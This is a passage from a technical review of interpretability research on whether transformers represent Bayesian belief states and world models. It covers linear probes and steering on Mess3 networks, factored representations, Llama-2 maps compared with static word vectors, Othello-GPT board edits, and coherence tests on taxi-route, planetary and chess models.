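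These controls don't show that the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, so we can calculate the beliefs from correct next-token probabilities. (The linear fit is still not automatic, because the last layer represents scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.)

A second process separates belief states from next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor must still remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

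No single layer contained the belief geometry, but Shai and colleagues recovered it by joining the activations from all layers into one vector. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in distances between the recovered points, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-token probabilities. This shows that the network retains information it needs only later. The result is weaker evidence that the network uses the simplex, because no block reads all the layers at once.

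### Whether training creates the triangle, and whether the network uses it

Longer training improves the match to the exact beliefs, but only up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as the original study. The belief probe's error and the excess prediction loss both fell smoothly. In one network trained ten times longer still, the probe's error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the activations converge on an arrangement close but not identical to the exact beliefs, since a transformer of finite size cannot calculate them exactly.

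An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat than shuffled beliefs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four states and six tokens, in versions where the tokens reveal the state clearly, moderately or barely. Linear probes explained 78 to 93 per cent of the variance in the exact beliefs, but probes on an untrained transformer and probes given only the last four tokens were about as accurate. An untrained transformer still passes on information about recent tokens, and these nearly determine the belief because the states in this process last only one to three steps on average. States in Mess3 last ten steps on average, which may be why training made a visible difference there.

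X also sorted the trained networks' activations into four groups, one for each state, and replaced an activation with one from another sequence. When the tokens clearly revealed the state, a replacement from a different group changed the output about 27 times as much as one from the same group. When the tokens barely revealed it, both kinds of replacement had tiny effects on the output.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the Mess3 network from the 2024 study uses the triangle. They changed its activations so that a probe's reading moved from one belief to another, then compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief. When they used an ordinary regression probe, the output hardly changed, even though this probe reproduced the fractal almost perfectly.

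The reason is how regression assigns weights. For each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

covariance with the belief / (variance of the component + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a component that the network uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the belief of 0.5. Its weight is 0.125. Another component has a variance of only 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001, which gives it a weight of 10. The probe then points almost entirely along the second component, and changing the activation in that direction does nothing. If λ/n is 0.01, the first weight stays almost the same and the second falls to 0.001.

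In the real network, more than 90 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on one component along which activations barely vary. When Emneby and colleagues used a penalty and chose its size by how well steering worked, the error after steering fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The resulting plane was also fairly close to one found by training directly on interventions. So the network uses a representation of its beliefs, but the plane that works for steering gives a visibly distorted triangle, and the directions that gave the clearest picture of the fractal have almost no effect on the output.

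### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule works one token at a time, and each update needs the result of the previous one. An attention head instead handles all positions in parallel and can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best such sum would look like:

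prior + (correction from token 1) + (correction from token 2) + …

Each correction is the change in belief that a token would cause if it were the only one the observer had seen. The correction gets smaller the further back the token is, because the process may have changed state since then.

In the two-state example, an A moves the belief in the first state from 0.5 to 0.682, a correction of 0.182. The correction from an earlier A is multiplied by 0.8 for each step back. After two As, the sum is 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, while the exact belief is 0.781. After four, the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.84. The sum is too high because each A adds as much as it would if it were the only one observed, whereas Bayes' rule gives less weight to an A that the observer already expected.

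Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream between the attention block and the MLP block. It contained a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the pattern these sums predict. The attention head also matched the theory. In a process where each step back should multiply a token's influence by 0.55, the attention weights decayed at that rate, and the vectors the head added for the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The MLP block then warped the intermediate pattern into a close match to the exact belief geometry.

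They also tested the case where the process usually leaves its current state. A token is then evidence for one state now and against it a step later, so its influence alternates in sign. One attention head should not be able to represent this, because attention weights cannot be negative. As expected, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. In transformers with two heads, one head added the positive contributions and the other added the negative ones.

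This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers derived the attention pattern from the process and then found it in the weights. But the predicted intermediate pattern fits best when each state emits its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the 2024 experiment used 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for how the MLP block completes the calculation.

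### Several hidden variables at once

A simplex with one corner for every possible situation soon becomes too large as variables are added. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief over them needs 242 dimensions, while five separate triangles, one per variable, need only ten.

Keeping a separate belief about each variable loses no information if the variables are independent given the tokens. Suppose two variables have two states each, and the probabilities of their first states are 0.7 and 0.6. We can then multiply to get the probabilities of the four combinations, which are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. If the variables are correlated given the tokens, we can't calculate these four probabilities from the original two alone.

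In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes with two related ones whose beliefs also vary in two dimensions. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five processes' outputs, but the transformer received only arbitrary token numbers. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The subspaces for different processes were nearly orthogonal. The main network's 120-dimensional residual stream was too small for the full joint belief, but a network four times as wide gave similar results.

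The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping them separate makes predictions worse. The networks still shrank their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, the activations later expanded into more dimensions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate representations. Another possible explanation is that training finds separate beliefs first because they provide most of the improvement in prediction.

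If language models also separate hidden variables, researchers could look for many small simplices instead of one that is far too large for the residual stream.

### From known processes to language models

In small transformers trained on a known process, linear probes can recover the beliefs, and the Mess3 network also uses them. What happens in a language model is much less clear, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Researchers have therefore tried several intermediate steps.

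In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted 12 open language models with sequences from hidden Markov models. The models' predictions generally approached the exact Bayesian ones as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe recovered a noisy version of the belief fractal. Replacing the encoded belief with one from another sequence changed the model's predictions accordingly, except in the earliest layers for a process that required long memory. Probes also decoded the beliefs in OLMo-2-1B, but replacing them did not have this effect.

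Even in Qwen, the representation with the most consistent causal effect was a prediction based on a fixed window of recent tokens, rather than a running belief. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models approximate the Bayesian answer without performing the step-by-step update. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models represent their estimates of numerical parameters on curved surfaces, so beliefs about numbers may not form a flat simplex.

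*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) steered Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction was the hidden variable, and it changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea controlled the steering and could therefore calculate the exact belief about the active direction at each token.

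A linear probe on a 110-million-parameter transformer trained on these documents explained 49 per cent of the variance in the beliefs. The figure was 41 per cent for a control model whose training text used the same eight directions but jumped between them at random. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the effects of each direction, and only the remaining 8 percentage points are evidence that the model learned how the variable moves. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction, when knowledge of the ring cannot help, which supports this interpretation.

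Jerpelea also looked at the average activation for each of the eight states, which is a different object from the belief simplex. A circle with the states in the correct order fitted these averages better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But it accounted for only 38 per cent of the variance between them, and eight random points would give about 29 per cent on average. Jerpelea did not test either geometry by intervention.

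### A search in Gemma 2 9B

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief simplices in Gemma 2 9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, without choosing a hidden variable in advance. The search used a published SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20.

Levinson sorted the latents into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the vectors in each group lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each token that activated a group, Levinson added up the contributions of that group's latents. Levinson then fitted a small neural network called AANet to approximate the resulting points as mixtures of a few learned corners. A group was a candidate if adding corners improved the reconstruction markedly up to some number, at least three, and little after that.

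On a small transformer trained on a known five-part process, this method found a separate group for each part, and the groups explained an average of 61 per cent of the variance in the beliefs. In Gemma, Levinson selected 13 candidate clusters of 4 to 26 latents each, eleven with three corners and two with four. When Levinson divided the latents into groups at random, three groups passed the same geometric screening. The lower number is unsurprising because the real groups were chosen to be nearly low-dimensional.

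#### The tiling artifact

A cluster can look like a simplex without encoding a mixture. Several latents may each cover a different region of a subspace, much as SAE latents can divide a curve into short pieces, and the method will still fit corners around them. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact and argues that the best single latent should then predict the next token as well as the mixture coordinates do.

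To test this, Levinson chose 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. For each one, a linear model predicted its log-probability from the mixture coordinates, and separate models predicted it from each latent alone. Levinson ran the test on activations near the corners and again on activations in the interior of the simplex, where a mixture should matter most. The table shows how often the mixture coordinates beat the best latent in the clusters that passed at least one test:

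| Cluster, by its approximate corners | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, technical terms | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Simple, third-person formal and instructional text | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |
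| Three null clusters | 0–22% | 0% | 0.15–0.36 |

Five of the 13 candidate clusters passed at least one test, and two of those passed both. None of the three null clusters passed either test, but with so few of them this contrast is weak. If five of the 16 clusters had passed at random, all three null clusters would have failed about 29 per cent of the time. Two of the null clusters, with 47 and 51 latents, were also much larger than any candidate, so their mixture coordinates had to beat the best of a larger set of latents.

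The test does not fully rule out tiling either. Suppose there are three kinds of context, each with its own latent that is either on or off, and a token has log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 in them. The best single latent explains 75 per cent of the variance. The mixture coordinates explain all of it because they identify all three contexts, even though no activation is a mixture. A stronger test would compare the coordinates with all the latents in the group together.

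#### Steering towards the corners

Levinson also steered the model towards individual corners, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched the description of the target corner. The test required the judge to recognise at least two of a cluster's corners in ordinary text. Eight candidates met this requirement and scored from 0.12 to 0.42. The null clusters scored from 0.15 to 0.36, so steering did not distinguish the candidates from random clusters.

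The cluster for grammatical person scored highest and was the only one with both a predictive advantage and a steering effect. The other four clusters that passed a prediction test did not qualify for steering, so they could not have shown both. Steering worked best between the first- and third-person corners. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner in unsteered text, although most of the examples near any corner were near that one. Levinson thinks the second-person corner may be a default state.

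In the interior of the simplex, this cluster's mixture coordinates had no predictive value, while its best latent still had some. If the coordinates were probabilities, an activation halfway between two corners should lead to predictions between those for the corners. The cluster therefore looks more like a few categories than a graded belief about who is speaking or being addressed.

Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence for belief-like geometry. They come from one layer of one model, and because the hidden variable is unknown, nobody can check whether a position in the simplex matches the correct probability. Researchers could make that check on a model trained on text with a planted variable, like Jerpelea's, by running the same search and comparing the mixture coordinates it finds with the exact beliefs.

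## World models: what decoded geometry shows and what it does not

When a probe turns the activations for city names into a map, or recovers the beliefs of an ideal observer, it is tempting to conclude that the network contains a model of the world. A world model here means internal structure that stands for the state of what the text or input is about, and that the network uses to produce its output. Getting from a decoded shape to a world model takes four premises:

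1. A simple probe can read a variable, such as a city's latitude, from the activations.
2. Simpler data, such as random vectors, an untrained network or word counts, do not allow an equally good reading.
3. The network uses the variable, so changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly.
4. The representation is coherent, so the network treats the same situation the same way however the input led there, and still does so in new situations.

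Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, the simplices formed by category vectors fail the comparison with simpler data, because the vectors of random categories also form simplices.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In the best-known example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*) tried to extract a geographic map from Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also predicted dates for historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines.

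Each probe's score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that its predictions explain. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for the world map, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.75 for headlines, but only 0.36 for New York. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Accuracy rose with model size and through the first half of the layers.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the model has three orthogonal unit vectors f, n and k, which mark a place as French, Norwegian or Kenyan. The probe 46f + 62n + 1k then returns a latitude of 46 for every French place, 62 for every Norwegian one and 1 for every Kenyan one. With enough countries, its output would look like a world map. But the geography would be in the probe's weights, which come from the training labels, and the model would represent only each place's country.

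To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place in that country, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 normally and 0.16 for countries the probe had not seen. The probe put these countries in roughly the right position relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence, since the model might instead have features for membership in regions that cross borders.

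They also found a "time neuron" in the 7-billion-parameter model. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is some evidence that the model uses its representation of time, though it comes from one neuron and three examples. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients" of a world model, which is a more modest claim than saying they have one.

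### What fixed word vectors already contain

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran probes on simpler word vectors for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, which they had not done themselves. The vectors came from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name.

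Probes on these averages of word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for probes on Llama-2-7B's activations. Part of the model's advantage could come from resolving which place or person a name refers to, which an average of word vectors cannot do.

Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns that vector by predicting the words around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. An article's vector is fixed too, but it belongs to one particular place or person. The table covers only names that have such a vector, which are somewhat easier for every method:

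| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
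| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors' R² matched Pythia's on places and was about as high as Llama-2's on dates. The GloVe vectors give some idea of how this works. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these associations help a probe predict longitude, even though none of the words refers to it.

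#### Countries and centuries

A predictor can get a high R² on a world map given only the country each place is in. Barenholtz calculated the score of one that uses the country's average coordinates as its prediction. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any of the language models. A predictor given only the century in which someone died scored 1.00 after rounding, because the dates cover almost 2,800 years.

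Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for that country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, so the original probe had mostly recovered which country each place was in.

However, Llama-2's activations also contain some information about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, probably because differences between countries no longer dominated the probe's training. Also removing what static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the information is therefore not linearly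 available from averaged word vectors, although richer word statistics might account for what remains. These results count against the idea that Llama-2's geographic map consists only of country labels.

#### Continents the probe has not seen

Barenholtz also trained probes with a whole continent left out. Every representation then had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average of the true values. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

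The longitude test may be too hard, because even an accurate map could fail it. Suppose a model arranged places on a globe in three dimensions of its activation space. Longitude is an angle around the globe's axis, so a linear probe trained without the Americas could not be expected to predict the right angles there. But latitude is roughly proportional to the distance above or below the plane of the equator, which a linear probe could extrapolate, so a globe would not explain the poor result for latitude.

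When Barenholtz left a whole period of history out of the probe's training data, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero. The language models' small advantage therefore does not come only from better sorting into centuries the probe was trained on.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The article vectors had an advantage because each was already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 had to identify who or what the name referred to. They also had the advantage of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the names. Even so, Llama-2's median error for places was less than a third of theirs. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, and results may differ for larger ones.

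The comparison also cannot show that a transformer has *only* word associations. Word associations carry geographical information because people write about neighbouring places in similar terms, and a network could use the same information to build a map. The result shows that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a map from word associations. Barenholtz proposes that researchers reporting a decoding result also run static vectors on the same items, then say how large the model's advantage is and whether it is finer sorting or a different kind of structure.

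The same problem affects claims about inner states. In 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction in 25 open models that separates sentences about pain from matched controls. They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. The language models reached 0.91 to 1.00, and averages of word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. The language models also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, but the word vectors did much worse on this test, at 0.66 to 0.71.

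For emotions, Barenholtz used a method that Sofroniew and colleagues had applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method finds directions from stories that convey an emotion without naming it, so the directions should reflect the concept and not the word. On similar stories from another model, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for random guessing. The vector for the emotion word alone was right 28 to 33 per cent of the time. Stories that avoid the word "grief" can still contain the vocabulary that usually goes with it. Both original studies also reported that steering changed the models' behaviour, which a comparison of decoding accuracy cannot address.

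### Othello-GPT and the edited board

An intervention can show whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello with random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model's input was only the list of squares where players had placed discs, with no information about the rules or the board.

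The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised games. A nonlinear probe on its seventh layer misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

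*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes also work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model. A single layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so the model may be able to estimate the board in fewer steps.

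To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original disc from unedited information. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors.

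After the edit, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 ordinary positions, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable positions are the more important test, because the model cannot have seen what follows them. The edit also had to produce a particular set of legal moves, which a general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to do.

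*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these interventions as confirming that the board representation has a causal role. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as an example of a model tracking a changing external state. The edits that moved the car in the mountain-car video model are the same kind of evidence.

### Readable is not the same as causal

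*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) suggests that Othello-GPT may be a favourable case. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints on four families of tasks with a fixed answer format. At each checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the relevant variable, how well the model's own output expressed it, and whether adding the probe's direction to the activation changed the answer.

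By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. The score for the largest model's own output rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.91 at the final checkpoint. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction affected the answer no more than adding a random direction did. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. In the remaining one, it pushed the answer the right way, but the effect had disappeared by the next checkpoint.

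Xun describes this as a lag, with representations becoming readable before they become causal. The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin, because no model showed a significant effect at the end of training. What the study found is a gap that did not close. (With 48 tests at this threshold, about two would look significant by chance.)

The models may still use the variable despite this gap. An ordinary probe on the Mess3 network also decoded the beliefs but couldn't steer the output, while a better-chosen probe could. Xun edited only one layer, and only along the direction the probe found. The tasks were narrow, and a replication on OLMo-2 models gave weaker results. The study is still a clear warning against treating an accurate probe as a way to control a model.

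Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured something closer to sensitivity than control. They took the subspace that a probe uses for a concept, such as part of speech, and calculated how much of the loss gradient lies in it:

share = (squared length of the gradients within the subspace) / (their total squared length)

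The gradient shows how a small change in the activation would affect the loss. A random 10-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional stream would contain about 0.5 per cent of the gradient's squared length. If the concept's subspace contains 2 per cent, about four times the share expected by chance, the loss is more sensitive to changes there than to changes in a typical random subspace. Wang and colleagues define Concept Energy as the logarithm of this ratio minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels.

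The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xun's order of events, because the two studies used different tasks, and the loss can be sensitive to a subspace even when a given direction in it doesn't push a particular answer the right way. Concept Energy also often fell, or rose again later, while the probe's accuracy stayed high. A probe's learning curve therefore doesn't show when training is acting on a concept.

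### Tests of coherence

Even if a network uses a variable, its representation of that variable may work only in familiar situations. Checking whether the network's predictions obey the rules of the domain can be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states without using any information about the board.

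#### Taxi routes

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model was trained only on shortest paths, another on shortest paths on slightly altered maps, and a third on random walks.

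They then used two tests that look further ahead than one turn. If two routes with the same destination lead to the same corner, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different corners, it should recognise the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The table shows the scores, where 1 is perfect, along with how often the models completed a valid route when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the turns at random:

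| Training routes | Probe reads current corner | Same corner, same continuations | Different corners, different continuations | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100 per cent of the time. A probe on an untrained network identified the current corner in only 10 per cent of cases, so the probe results in the first column reflect something the models learned. But the two models trained on shortest paths failed almost completely after detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, they had to add flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional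 errors by a model with an otherwise good map do not explain the result.

The scores may exaggerate the incoherence somewhat. The tests count a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. A model trained on shortest paths may give legal but roundabout turns a very low probability, even if it represents the streets correctly. The detour results do not depend on this threshold.

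The training data made a similar difference in Othello. The Othello-GPT with the editable board, which was trained on random games, did well on both coherence tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately.

Changing the training objective can also help, but it has risks. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several tokens ahead. This made activations more similar for routes that share a future. On street networks, the cosine similarity between activations with the same position and goal rose from 0.22 to 0.32.

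However, training a model to predict more than one step ahead can teach it shortcuts that don't exist. In a small example with the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, C and D both lead to E, so training to predict two steps ahead strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to the activation the model later reaches. The penalty raised the similarity to 0.38 and produced more legal routes.

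#### Planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a network can reuse its representation for a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it only a small share of the correct answers for our own solar system, and it predicted the forces poorly.

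Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. With more training data for the model, a search for a formula to describe its force predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

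This shows that the transformer did not learn a reusable law of gravity, but its original task did not require one, because orbits can be predicted from Kepler's ellipses without calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also distinguishes fitting an orbit's shape from capturing the mechanism behind it, and notes that the reason for the transformer's failure remained unclear. Earlier, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network's architecture, and that network did recover the law of gravitation.

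Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models on new tasks that depend only on the board. If a model reuses its board representation, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The pretrained transformer did so 70 per cent of the time, and a transformer without pretraining did so 71 per cent of the time. Pretraining on Othello gave no advantage on this measure, even though the pretrained models make legal moves. A network can evidently use a representation for its original task without using it when it learns a new one.

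#### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched directly for failures in chess models. They trained 24 models on either random games or human and computer games, using several training objectives. A model is sound if it never makes an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. To test this, an adversary played White against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model was most likely to reply with an illegal one.

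None of the 24 models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves on 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of test positions. Yet one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against the adversary. When White instead played the model's highest-probability moves, the figure was only 17 per cent.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, losing to the adversary in just under 39 per cent of games. But when games began with 60 random moves, it lost 86 per cent of them. This suggests the model had seemed robust mainly because it kept games close to familiar positions. Many models also became unreliable after move 150, the maximum length in their training data, although the rules of chess stay the same after that point.

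Soundness is a strict standard, since one illegal move is enough to fail. The results for the board probes are more relevant to geometry. Balogh and Jelasity tried an adversary that chose moves to make the probe decode the board incorrectly. In the 10-million-game model, this caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. Even when the attack worked, the model's move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, which means the model made an illegal move even though the correct position could be read from its activations.

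Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have little causal role in most of their models. But their probes read only the last layer, where the model has already finished most of its computation. The Othello experiments edited the board representation in earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity did not, so their models may still use a board representation there.

### Which evidence each shape supplies

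The findings differ in which of the four premises they support. The table leaves out decoding itself, since researchers had found or fitted a shape or variable in every case:

| Finding | Compared with simpler data | Use by the network | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplices of category vectors | Random categories form them too | Not tested | Not tested |
| Circles of weekdays and months | Word counts reproduce them | Edits change answers in two models | Tested only on calendar questions |
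| Curve for characters in a line | A fixed vector per word cannot carry the count | Edits change line breaks | Tested only on line breaking |
| Belief triangle in the Mess3 network | Training improves the fit | Edits work with a well-chosen probe | Close to the exact beliefs |
| Maps and timelines in Llama-2 | Static vectors reproduce most of the accuracy | One neuron changes predicted decades | Maps fail on unseen continents |
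| Othello board | Far better than an untrained network | Edits produce the right legal moves | Good in play, no advantage on new tasks |
| Position on a taxi route | Far better than an untrained network | Not tested | Poor for shortest paths, mixed for random walks |

A failed comparison with simpler data does not cancel evidence of use, as the circles of weekdays and months show.

### Partial and local models

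One objection to the coherence tests is that they are too strict. A street map without one-way signs is still a map, and Kepler had a model of the solar system even though it contained no forces. A network could likewise have a model that covers only what its task requires.

The Othello results fit this reply quite well. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a move. On new tasks, the models also gave more similar answers for two boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves. A transformer can manage with a partial board because it has access to every earlier move at each step, so it doesn't have to carry the whole position forward.

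A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the model works out the board with many local rules instead of one general procedure. This is compatible with the editing results, since the rules explain how the model computes a square's state and the edits show that it then uses that state.

The reply becomes untestable, however, if every successful prediction counts as evidence of some partial model. The program that drops discs at random would then have one too, since it nearly always makes a legal move. A testable claim has to specify the variable, the change in output that an edit should cause, and the range of inputs over which this should hold. For Othello-GPT, the variable is the owner of each square, and changing it should change which moves are legal, even on boards that no game can reach. For the taxi models trained on shortest paths, the evidence supports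 only the claim that position can be decoded on ordinary routes. For Llama-2's world map, it supports the claim that a place's country can be decoded, along with some information about location within that country, but nobody has yet edited a city's location on that map and checked whether the model's answers change to match.
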